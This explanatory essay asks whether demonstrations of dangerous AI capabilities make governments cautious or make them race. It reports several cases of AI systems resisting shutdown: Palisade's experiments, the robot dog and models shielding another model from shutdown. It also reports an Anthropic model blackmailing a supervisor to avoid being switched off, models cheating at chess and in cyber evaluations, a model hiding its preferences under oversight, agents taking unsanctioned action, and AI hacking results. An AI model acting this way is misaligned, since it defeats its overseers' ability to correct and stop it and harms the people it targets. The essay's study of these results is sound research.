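# Do demonstrations of dangerous AI capabilities make governments cautious or make them race?

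## What officials are shown and what counts as racing

A dangerous-capability demonstration is a test, briefing, publication or incident that shows an audience an AI system doing something that could cause serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack, helping with a biological weapon, or acting against the people who run it. AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers stage such demonstrations, and many hope that officials who see the danger will slow AI development or regulate it.

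Critics doubt that states react this way. The officials with the most say over such a technology work in defence, intelligence and foreign policy. Together with the legislators who oversee them, they make up a country's security establishment. Someone in that position who watches an AI system break into a network may conclude that the system is a weapon, that a rival will soon have one, and that the safest course is to get one first. Racing here means speeding up development or military adoption, or refusing limits on them, to stay ahead of a rival state. The rivals in this debate are nearly always the United States and China.

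### Two kinds of demonstration

A capability demonstration mainly shows how much an AI system can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. In April 2026 it gave hacking exercises to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

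A control-failure demonstration mainly shows that an AI system did something its makers or users did not want, as in laboratory experiments where models resist shutdown. AISI has also published such findings. In July 2026 it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

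Many events demonstrate both a dangerous capability and a failure of control. AISI also disclosed in 2026 that, during a routine hacking test, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had set out to measure a skill but found a control failure, which was serious because the agents were skilled enough to act outside the test. The break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 also showed both. Whoever stages or reports such an event cannot decide in advance what officials will learn from it, because some will notice what the agents could do and others will notice that nobody told them to do it.

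### How demonstrations reach officials

Several routes were in use at once in Britain in late November 2026. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned a parliamentary committee that AI might outrun human control. He relied on a letter from AISI briefing him about the risks. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he had asked the institute to publish it. In the letter's central judgement, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them.

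AISI had also shown Burnham the results of a new hacking test before he spoke and before it published them, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. He had spoken that weekend to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A real attack had just forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham told the committee that AI tools had enabled the attack, though the authorities did not yet know who was behind it, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

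The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* collects opinions on which of these moved him. In the *Financial Times*'s view, AI had seemed largely peripheral to Burnham when he took office in July. Tom Ough of *UnHerd* wrote that it took both the attack and the letter to get him worked up about it. Both are outsiders' interpretations of his thinking. Because a briefing, a hearing, a set of test results and an incident all fell within about a week, nobody can say with confidence what effect any single demonstration had.

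Officials also read what companies publish. Developers commonly release a new frontier model with a system card or similar safety report describing the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September, announced the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability on its own scale. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had already said on 7 August that the company could not rule this out. Such statements both warn officials and advertise to customers, which gives sceptics a reason to discount them.

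The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no product to sell, but its reports don't advise officials on what to do. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, presents AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report as data for decision makers, not as policy recommendations. The report found that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that two newer models had substantially exceeded even that trend.

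### The 32-step network attack

AISI's account of Mythos Preview included a longer test, which shows what a capability demonstration consists of. The institute had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines on four sub-networks. An AI agent starts with access to the network and instructions to attack it, and must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do the same.

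Ordinary hacking exercises test one skill at a time. The longer simulation tests whether a model can keep a plan going across many machines when later steps depend on earlier ones. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps fall into nine milestones, so a run that stalls halfway still yields a score.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on this network and on a second one that simulates an industrial control system. Performance rose log-linearly with the computation a model could use while working, so each doubling of computation produced a roughly similar gain, with no plateau observed. A score on this test therefore depends on how much computation the model was allowed, and someone willing to pay for more may get further.

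Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. In results AISI published in April 2026, it did so in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

With only ten runs for each version, the difference between three successes and six could be due to chance. The industrial simulation is better evidence of improvement, because the April version could not complete it and the newer one solved it in 3 of 10 runs. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes part of the public disagreement about the model's strength to this change of versions, since some testers had used an earlier one with cyber abilities very close to GPT-5.5's.

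The network had no human defenders, and the test did not penalize a model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

The institute spent five months building a harder test to narrow that gap. The new network, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

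On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

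In these tests, AISI ran the models without the safeguards that the public versions have. The network had automated protection software but again no human defenders, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI nonetheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports.

Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on cyber defence, read the results more cautiously. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Within eight months,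 the published evidence had moved from occasional success on a weak network to consistent success on a much stronger one. It was still unclear whether the models could succeed against alert human defenders.

### From demonstration to policy

A demonstration changes policy only by changing what officials believe. The dispute over whether it leads to caution or racing is about three of those beliefs: how much the technology could help or harm their country, whether the people who build or deploy it can correct and stop it, and what the rival has, wants and will do next.

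The Last Ones is strong evidence of AI's power but almost no evidence about control, because the model did what its testers directed it to do. It gave no information about the rival until AISI ran Chinese models on the same network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2, then the best at hacking among open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run), got about as far as an Anthropic model released less than seven months earlier. Across all its cyber tests, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models.

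Whether an official becomes cautious or wants to race depends a good deal on how her beliefs combine. If she comes to think the technology is far more powerful but changes her mind about nothing else, she has more reason to want it first. If she also comes to doubt that anyone can control it, winning the race is worth less to her, since her own country might suffer an accident. News that the rival is half a year behind can make her more willing to pause, because her country could slow down and still be ahead, or more eager to race, because the lead seems worth protecting.

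Officials' beliefs about how powerful AI is are also hard to separate from their beliefs about the rival. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that attack skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming. If that is right, a rival can acquire a model capable of hacking without a hacking programme, just by improving its ordinary AI, and a state that wants the economic benefits of general AI cannot easily avoid the hacking ability that comes with it.

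The last step, from belief to policy, depends on a country's position as well as on the evidence. AISI publishes its results, so British and American officials could read the same ones. Burnham responded by calling for four guardrails (human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and keeping the technology from bad actors) and planning a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries in 2027. Donald Trump, who has made winning the AI race against China a national priority, had said in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Britain is not one of the two leading AI powers and would give up less under a global limit, so its caution is weak evidence of how either of them would respond to the same demonstration.

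### Signs of racing and of caution

Officials' beliefs are private, so the argument has to rest on what governments do. Evidence of racing includes public money for faster development, quicker military adoption, looser safety rules, refusal of limits at home or abroad, and secrecy about what the state is building. Race rhetoric, public language that presents AI as a contest one state must win, is also evidence of racing, but it deserves less weight than a budget or a rule because politicians give up little by using it.

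Signs of caution include legal duties to test models before release, delayed releases, and agreements with rivals. These also vary in firmness. Burnham's compact is so far an aim. Anthropic went further by announcing on 30 November that it would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safety, but it is a company, not a state. Spending on safety tests is another rough measure. WSOC-TV puts the budget of the American counterpart to AISI at about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British figure. That shows a low priority for testing, which is consistent with racing but does not establish it.

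Much of what governments do after a demonstration is neither caution nor racing. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) responded to the Zero Energy result with defensive advice for British organisations, telling them to repair flaws within hours, disconnect systems that do not need the internet, and rehearse for an attack. A state can do all of this while it is racing or while it is negotiating.

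Restricted access is another measure that can serve either purpose. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* describes Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected technology vendors so that they could find and fix software flaws. AISI's work on open-weight models supports reading this as caution, because if freely available models trail by some months, defenders with early access can use those months to prepare. But the project also leaves an unusually strong hacking model with an American company and the partners it picks, and Chinese security officials have little reason to see that as a safety measure.

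Export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and other inputs to a rival, raise the same difficulty. A government may impose them to stop a dangerous technology from spreading, to give its own developers time to proceed carefully, or simply to stay ahead, and the policy looks the same in each case when it is announced. What the government does with the time it gains is better evidence. The controls count as caution if its own developers then accept tests and delays, and as racing if they build as fast as before. Testing can also serve both purposes. In the summer of 2026, AISI and its American counterpart jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. The assessment measured both the danger the model posed and the American lead.

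## The case that demonstrations make officials cautious

Many of the researchers who stage demonstrations believe that officials seldom act on an argument alone. The argument for expecting AI to escape human control is largely theoretical. A system that pursues almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it cannot reach the goal if it is switched off. An official can find no flaw in this reasoning and still dismiss it as science fiction. It is harder for her to dismiss the risk after watching a model disable its own off switch.

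Anthropic ran one of its best-known tests with policymakers in mind. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the company gave its Claude 4 model fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), said the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people".

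Researchers aim their demonstrations at officials because companies cannot make each other slow down. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". A company that believes this and slows down by itself falls behind the others, but a law slows every developer in the country at once.

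In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that an accident with an uncontrolled AI could start anywhere, so countries have to prevent it everywhere. If they coordinated perfectly, he argues, they could agree not to run the dangerous experiments, and nobody would strictly need to solve the technical problem of control. But a government can bind only its own companies, so demonstrations will lead rival countries to show restraint only if they persuade officials on both sides and each side believes the other is persuaded.

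### Palisade Research's experiments

Palisade Research is an American nonprofit that runs experiments on AI agents and takes the results to officials. Its best-known experiment tests whether models let people turn them off. As Thorstad describes it, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

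The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when they made clear that it should comply even if this interrupted its task, and to 2% only when they said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

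Thorstad thinks this proves little about catastrophe. Palisade studied a single task in which nobody could be hurt, and most of the persistent resistance came from one of the 13 models. Thorstad is right about models that were instructed to comply. Without that instruction, however, models from two companies resisted in nearly every run, and people who deploy an agent will not always think to tell it that it may be switched off.

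TIME reports that in an earlier Palisade experiment, at the start of 2025, researchers had seven models try to beat Stockfish, a chess engine much stronger than any human player, and ran hundreds of trials with each. Without any hint, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat by tampering with the game in 37% of trials, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so in 11%. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of trials. Two newer OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, did not cheat, and TIME could not establish whether the company had made them more honest or had only blocked this one trick. Palisade says it later repeated the experiment with o3 and found a larger effect.

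Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's executive director, told TIME to treat the rates as approximate because developers change their models without notice. The rates therefore do not establish a trend. Palisade describes most such research as "existence proofs", which show that a model can behave a certain way under some conditions but reveal much less about when and why it does so. An existence proof may be enough for a briefing, because one good counterexample can refute an official's belief that AI systems only do what people tell them.

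In February 2026, Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* described a language model controlling a robot dog, with orders to patrol a room that contained a large red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. Telling it explicitly to allow shutdown made this rarer in simulated trials but did not end it. The finding adds little scientifically to the earlier counterexample, but a legislator can understand it without knowing anything about software.

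### Briefings in Washington

By the end of 2025 Palisade had briefed dozens of policymakers, including members of Congress and executive branch officials, and had a full-time representative in Washington. Members of Congress have cited its findings in hearings. Its staff also explain other groups' work, such as the research organisation METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Palisade says the shutdown experiment gives officials a concrete example of the control problem, and that officials take a significant interest in self-replication, where a model spreads copies of itself. These claims come from a fundraising appeal, so they are weak evidence of what the officials thought.

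The staff have learned by trial which exercises work. In one exercise from their test briefings, they give the group a simple cipher and a minute or two to think about how to solve it. Then they give the cipher to DeepSeek R1 and let the group read the model's reasoning as it tries one hypothesis after another and finds the answer, usually much faster than they could. Participants often begin by insisting that AI cannot be creative or cannot really think. Afterwards they stop raising the objection, though some might still agree with it if asked, and some are unimpressed. An earlier version with a graduate-level maths problem failed because participants could follow neither the problem nor the reasoning, and concluded only that computers are good at computer things.

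The cipher exercise is a capability demonstration in which nothing goes wrong, and participants leave it believing that AI is more powerful than they had thought. Palisade also demonstrates AI's hacking skill. It ran a live competition with the training company Hack The Box in which AI agents solved 19 of 20 challenges and matched the best human teams. Officials often ask Palisade's staff what frontier models can do. An official who sees only the capability part of a briefing learns nothing about whether anyone can control the technology, and if the model shown is Chinese, she may also learn that China is good at building it.

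Palisade's staff know that they could simply frighten people. One of them, who joined in November 2024, has described the organisation's early work as "scary demos" and tests of hacking ability. A critic had listed its publications from before 2025 and found that nearly all of them concerned misuse, such as stripping the safeguards from freely available models or automating deception. The staff member largely agreed, but said that Palisade was moving away from this work because scaring people is not very helpful by itself. The staff now look for evidence that changes what an audience thinks AI is, and they treat the surprise or fear that usually comes with it as a sign that the evidence has worked. The change is incomplete, since in 2025 they still spent time on a robotics project that the same person expected to support none of their main arguments.

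For a demonstration in April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and researchers from the Department of Homeland Security invited all House members to try "jailbroken" models, whose safeguards someone has bypassed. Politico reported, in an article the committee reproduced, that the briefing showed how easily bad actors could use such models to build a bomb or plan an attack. That danger depends on who uses the model, so a legislator could leave wanting stronger safeguards or better policing, but with no more reason than before to doubt that her own country's laboratories and armed forces can use AI safely.

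Officials can interpret even the control-failure work as a warning about enemies. Ladish told TIME he hoped for more pressure from the government and for officials to "recognize that this is a national security threat". He meant the AI systems themselves, but many security officials will think of threats from other states, because they spend their careers on those.

### A race already under way

People who fear that demonstrating a dangerous AI capability will make governments want it might prefer not to show it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the danger of drawing attention to a powerful possibility an attention hazard. There was some reason to keep quiet before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because few policymakers knew what large language models could do. Advocates of demonstrations argue that governments now know about the technology's power, so there is less reason to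 hide it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, changed his mind on similar grounds. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he says he used to oppose openness about progress towards AGI, by which he means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expected announcements to make rivals race harder, but now thinks rivals "will be racing pretty much as hard as they can regardless".

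Kokotajlo also argues against keeping AI progress secret. He expects the Chinese government to find out about American progress whether or not the American public does. He points out that the Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from Congress but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. If AI follows that pattern, a secret project would shut out the legislators and scientists who might have slowed it down, while China would still learn about it. He wants the public to know what the latest systems can do and outside experts to examine the developers' case that the systems are safe, without terrorists getting the models.

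He says he is not confident in this view. The view depends on how much faster the rivals could still go. Around the time ChatGPT appeared, a critic of the same reasoning guessed that the largest training runs cost no more than about $200 million, a trivial sum for the American or Chinese government. So a race could speed up a lot even after it had started. Some advocates reply that governments would slow the race by joining it, because they would split scarce talent and chips among more projects. That might hold for a while, but governments can also pay for more chips and train more people.

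There is better evidence that officials were already interested in AI, and that some were interested in controlling it. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) report that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic are paying more attention to loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. They cite California's Senate Bill 53 and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in Congress. Their employer, Apollo Research, produces demonstrations of control failures and has an interest in the subject. Still, because these bills exist, it is hard to argue that keeping quiet would keep the subject away from governments. If officials will form a view of AI anyway, advocates would rather they did so after seeing a control failure than after seeing only the hacking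 scores.

### Designing a demonstration for restraint

A few people who work on AI safety have discussed online what kind of demonstration would make rival states stop together. One proposal is to threaten particular leaders of several countries at once, in a way that each of them feels personally. The demonstration would harm nobody, so that its makers stay out of jail. It would rely on a powerful but narrow ability, with just enough general intelligence to make clear that the system directs itself and is not merely a weapon that a state would want to own.

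These conditions make sense given the beliefs that push states towards racing. If only the American president felt threatened, Beijing might see an opportunity. If the system looked like a tool, each government would try to get it before the other did. Keeping it narrow presumably also helps, because that avoids showing states a general ability they would all want for their economies and armies.

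It is hard to see how anyone could satisfy all of the conditions at once. A capability that frightens several heads of government would also be useful against any one of them. If an American laboratory built the system, Chinese leaders who felt threatened by it would probably conclude that the Americans had a new weapon, even if the laboratory insisted that the system acted on its own.

Other advocates would rather wait for a real event and make good use of it. For example, a developer might catch one of its models trying to copy itself out of the company's computers. That would demonstrate both skill and disobedience, and few people could mistake it for a weapon working as intended. Milder incidents, such as a model sometimes writing insecure code or talking about escape when prompted to, would probably not suffice. But convincing evidence may arrive late. One researcher, when asked what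 it would take to change their mind, said an AI taking control of a data centre, and by then people might no longer be able to stop it.

One remedy is to ask officials in advance what they would accept as proof and, if possible, what they would then do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from February 2026, offers them a scale with five warning levels. At Level 0, nobody has observed any indicator of loss of control in research, testing or real use. Palisade's results alone seem to put the world past Level 0. Palisade says the American government has almost no ability to limit the riskiest systems. It plans to help draft policy proposals so that officials have them ready when they decide to act.

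A demonstration can also come with policy recommendations. In *AI Strategic Deception*, Westover and Blair present a student demonstration from MIT in which a model hides its preferences when it detects human oversight. Alongside it, they call for outside safety audits, proof of safety before development, and international standards modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and they tell their audience that nobody wins an AI arms race. An official will know what the presenters want, but she can still accept the evidence and draw her own conclusion.

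### Which doubts a demonstration can remove

Some people don't worry about AI because they think it will stay weak for a long time, and a capability demonstration can change their minds. Others expect it to become very powerful but remain obedient, or to grow wiser and kinder as it grows more intelligent. Watching a model break into a network gives them no reason to reconsider. This is a serious problem for the case for caution, because officials who come to believe in AI's power without doubting its obedience have more reason to race.

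Advocates reply that demonstrations of control failure are evidence against the belief that models will obey. They are partly right, since a model that resists shutdown is disobeying on that occasion. But a technically skilled viewer can usually inspect the set-up and explain the model's behavior. She may say that the model pursued the goal the researchers gave it, as they built it to do.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* is a careful version of this response to Palisade's shutdown experiment. It reports a similar test on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which anything except immediate compliance counted as a failure. The model passed in only 7% of 1,000 runs when it had no warning, and in 84% when the researchers told it beforehand to allow a shutdown. It complied every time when they made clear that shutdown came before everything else, even if they added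 that a newer model would replace it. The same instructions ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini. All three models also complied whenever the shutdown came after they had finished the task.

The DeepMind team concluded that the models had received two conflicting instructions and that it was unclear which mattered more. In the team's view, the behaviour points to a risk of accidents and gives little evidence that models want to survive. The team did not claim that its wording would work everywhere. Palisade's clarified instructions had not fully removed the resistance, and the team confirmed that they worked less well than its own.

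In a reply to the post, one critic argued that this misses what is worrying. The model had worked out that staying on would help it finish its job, and the critic said the same reasoning applies to almost any job. Developers can forbid the unwanted actions they think of, but they cannot think of them all, and training on longer tasks may strengthen such reasoning. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that the results fit a simpler explanation, that the model just tries to complete its current task. He wrote that he no longer considered the experiment evidence of a deeper drive, though it did not rule one out.

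Both readings give an official some reason for care, but they lead to different policies, and she cannot tell from Palisade's experiment which is correct. If unclear instructions are at fault, her engineers can work on the problem while the country keeps racing, as armed forces do with other technologies that cause accidents. If training makes models harder to stop as they become more capable, whichever state wins the race may be unable to correct its own system, so she has a reason to seek restraint on both sides.

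Later evidence is broader, so critics can no longer say that everything rests on one maths exercise. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper from two University of California campuses in which researchers gave seven American and Chinese models a task that would lead to the shutdown of another AI model. All seven acted to protect the other model, and the researchers reported deception and disabled shutdown mechanisms. The researchers again built the situation themselves, but the unsanctioned actions that AISI's agents took during a routine hacking test are harder to call contrived.

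Even a successful demonstration of this kind may leave determined sceptics far from alarmed. In a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and others, AI sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 0.1%. They expected to raise it to 1% if evaluators found a model that could replicate by itself and avoid shutdown, but only to 0.25% after a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. The participants were guessing how their own opinions would change, and they were not necessarily officials. But their answers support the advocates on one point, since the sceptics expected proof of lost control to move them more than a large death toll would.

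Some of the remaining confidence is in people and institutions. Many people assume that nobody would be foolish enough to run an AI that could kill on a large scale, or that management or the government would step in first. No safe demonstration can refute this assumption, because it is about what people will do when the danger is real. Security officials have a particular reason to believe it, since they would be the ones stepping in. An official can accept everything Palisade shows her about AI and still trust her own organisation to handle it better than the rival would.

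## The case that demonstrations draw states into a race

An official who trusts her own organisation that much would naturally want her side to have the technology soon. Critics of demonstrations expect many officials to reason this way. Their worry is older than today's AI systems and began as a point about information in general.

### The attention hazard

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues ways in which true information can cause harm. An enemy has countless ways to attack a country and must search for the best one. A government that says publicly which attack it fears most narrows that search. In Bostrom's example, if a country concentrates its discussion of defence on viruses, an enemy may infer that viruses are more promising than conventional explosives. This helps the enemy even if he already knew about viruses, because it tells him which option to pursue. The better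 the defenders are at identifying their worst weaknesses, the more their conclusions help him.

Bostrom also describes an idea hazard, in which learning that something is possible makes people more likely to attempt it. After a successful nuclear test, a rival's physicists know that their own project can work, even if they have no blueprint. His evocation hazard is the risk that a vivid account provokes reactions that a dry one would not. Researchers who want their results to be visceral rely on this effect, but they cannot be sure which reaction they will get.

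Bostrom still did not recommend silence. Clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom set out to list the hazards, not to estimate how common or serious they are, and he hoped that studying large risks reduces them on balance.

He did see a problem for states that lead in military technology. If rivals can copy each generation of weapons soon after it appears, a leader that moves faster does not get further ahead, and both sides get more destructive weapons sooner. AI may be such a technology, since open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones at hacking.

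The attention hazard applies less well to states developing AI than to small groups seeking weapons. A small group with little money must choose among many weapons, so a hint about which to pursue helps it a great deal. A large state can pursue most of them at once, and it has commercial reasons to develop AI whether or not anyone fears it. Drawing attention to AI therefore does the most harm when few officials are already paying attention to it.

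### Early debates about telling governments

In the early 2010s few officials paid attention to advanced AI, and people who worried about it disagreed about whether to alert them. Shulman (2011) warned that states might adopt obviously risky systems for competitive advantage, and that the powers most optimistic or cavalier about the risk would be more likely to lead. If he was right, alerting every government at once would help the reckless ones most.

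Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's account of a conversation with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, about whether the American government might prevent the creation of advanced AI because of the danger. The consensus was that it would not, since prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power would create it first. Chalmers recalled this in a footnote, and cadets do not make policy. But the group could accept that advanced AI was dangerous and still reach this conclusion, because on their reasoning a Chinese system would be far riskier than an American one.

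The 2013 essay reports a friend's advice not to publicise AI arms races at all, because governments might take the idea seriously and start racing earlier, leaving less time for safety research. The writer guessed that this risk was small because popular films had already made super-powerful AI a familiar idea. Governments also had to understand the technology before they could design limits or inspections for it. Officials who thought about AI decades ahead would be freer to negotiate, because a delay would do them little harm, whereas officials who noticed late might panic. The writer also thought that a race between governments could be better than one among a dozen private developers, since governments might impose a moratorium.

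Some early readers were less sure. One suggested that governments might overlook AI until it was too late for them to build it first, because noticing it was probably nobody's job, and that people should encourage them to keep overlooking it. Another questioned whether the writer should have posted the idea publicly when the main open question was whether to discuss it in public at all.

When the question came up again on a forum in 2017, one user argued that it was useful for the public to associate AI with the *Terminator* films, because governments do not race to build something they find laughable. A critic replied that advocates were mostly spreading awareness of the risk, not the capability, and that nobody had shown why better-informed leaders would be more likely to race than to cooperate. A third view was that advocates should educate only the researchers who might build AGI. The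 critic's reply depends on whether people can learn about the risk without learning about the capability, which is still the main point in dispute.

### Race rhetoric

By the late 2010s politicians and companies were describing AI as a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the risks of this narrative as well as those of an actual race. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and governance and that conflict would become more likely, and they looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which draws on their paper, describes how talk of a race could do damage by itself, because people who think they are in a fierce competition start to treat ethical considerations as "impediments" and drop them.

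In slides for a talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) described AI as many separate competitions with changing leaders, and he regarded AGI as speculative. But he thought AGI might at some point come to seem imminent, and that states might then decide there was no room for many winners. "Beliefs matter", he noted. A state can start racing for AGI long before anyone is close to building it if its officials think someone is close, and an impressive demonstration could persuade them of that.

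Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that the spectre of all-powerful AI makes nations compete to control it and benefit from it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. If that is correct, researchers who demonstrate dangers can encourage a race even though they usually avoid race rhetoric, because officials will think of China without being prompted.

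### From danger to race in four steps

The attention hazard and the criticism of race rhetoric combine into a single argument. Evidence that an AI system is dangerous is also evidence that it is powerful. A security official who sees the evidence asks what a rival would do with such a system. Her government then speeds up its own work and keeps it secret, and once speed is its priority, it sees safety work as a delay.

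When a demonstration shows an AI system escaping human control, its danger is less closely tied to its power, because a military has little use for a weapon it can't control. But an official may still expect her own country's engineers to fix the control problem and keep the capability.

She may ask about accidents as well as the rival, but the West Point discussion suggests that worrying about accidents need not change her answer, because she can expect her own country's AI to be dangerous and still prefer it to the alternative.

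*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes what would follow if the United States and China both put enormous value on being first to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They would have less time to solve alignment, would divert money and effort from safety research, and would find it much harder to cooperate on that research. Secrecy would also make public debate harder. According to the paper, officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable, though this is a conjecture about how future officials would behave. But secrecy might also slow the race, as Center on Long-Term Risk points out, because rival teams would hide advances in capability from each other as well as safety insights.

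According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), racing involves being willing to give up some safety for a competitive advantage, and a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. A demonstration that prompts one country to race may therefore lead a rival to race too, even if the rival never saw the demonstration.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that safety standards for American military AI are already falling. They say that AI companies and safety organisations invoke both an arms race with China and speculative existential risks, and that this speeds up the adoption of systems that would fail the tests other defence equipment has to pass. They also argue that talk of catastrophe displaces ordinary safety engineering, which checks whether a system is reliable enough for a particular job.

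The history that Khlaaf and Myers West recount suggests that a race need not have this effect. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, developed formal methods for analysing acceptable risk during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, and a much lower target for designers. A state can evidently compete hard and still set explicit limits on risk. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that the United States has not set such limits for AI and has let the developers decide what is acceptable.

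### Why a warning shot might backfire

Some people who expect governments to become cautious are waiting for a warning shot, an alarming but survivable event that makes people take a larger danger seriously. In 2022 a staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk from advanced AI, explained why he thought a warning shot might make things worse. He meant a very destructive event widely blamed on AI, about as sudden as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and at least a tenth as deadly. He gave a 12% chance that one would ever happen.

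One of his reasons was that the event could convince everyone that AI is extremely powerful and that they need to invest far more in it. Most of the others had little to do with rival states. The strictest rules would probably come in the most safety-conscious places, so they would slow careful developers more than reckless ones. A government might ban or nationalise private projects and then build the technology itself, perhaps less carefully. Frightened people also make poor decisions about complicated problems, and a public backlash could turn AI researchers against the idea of safety.

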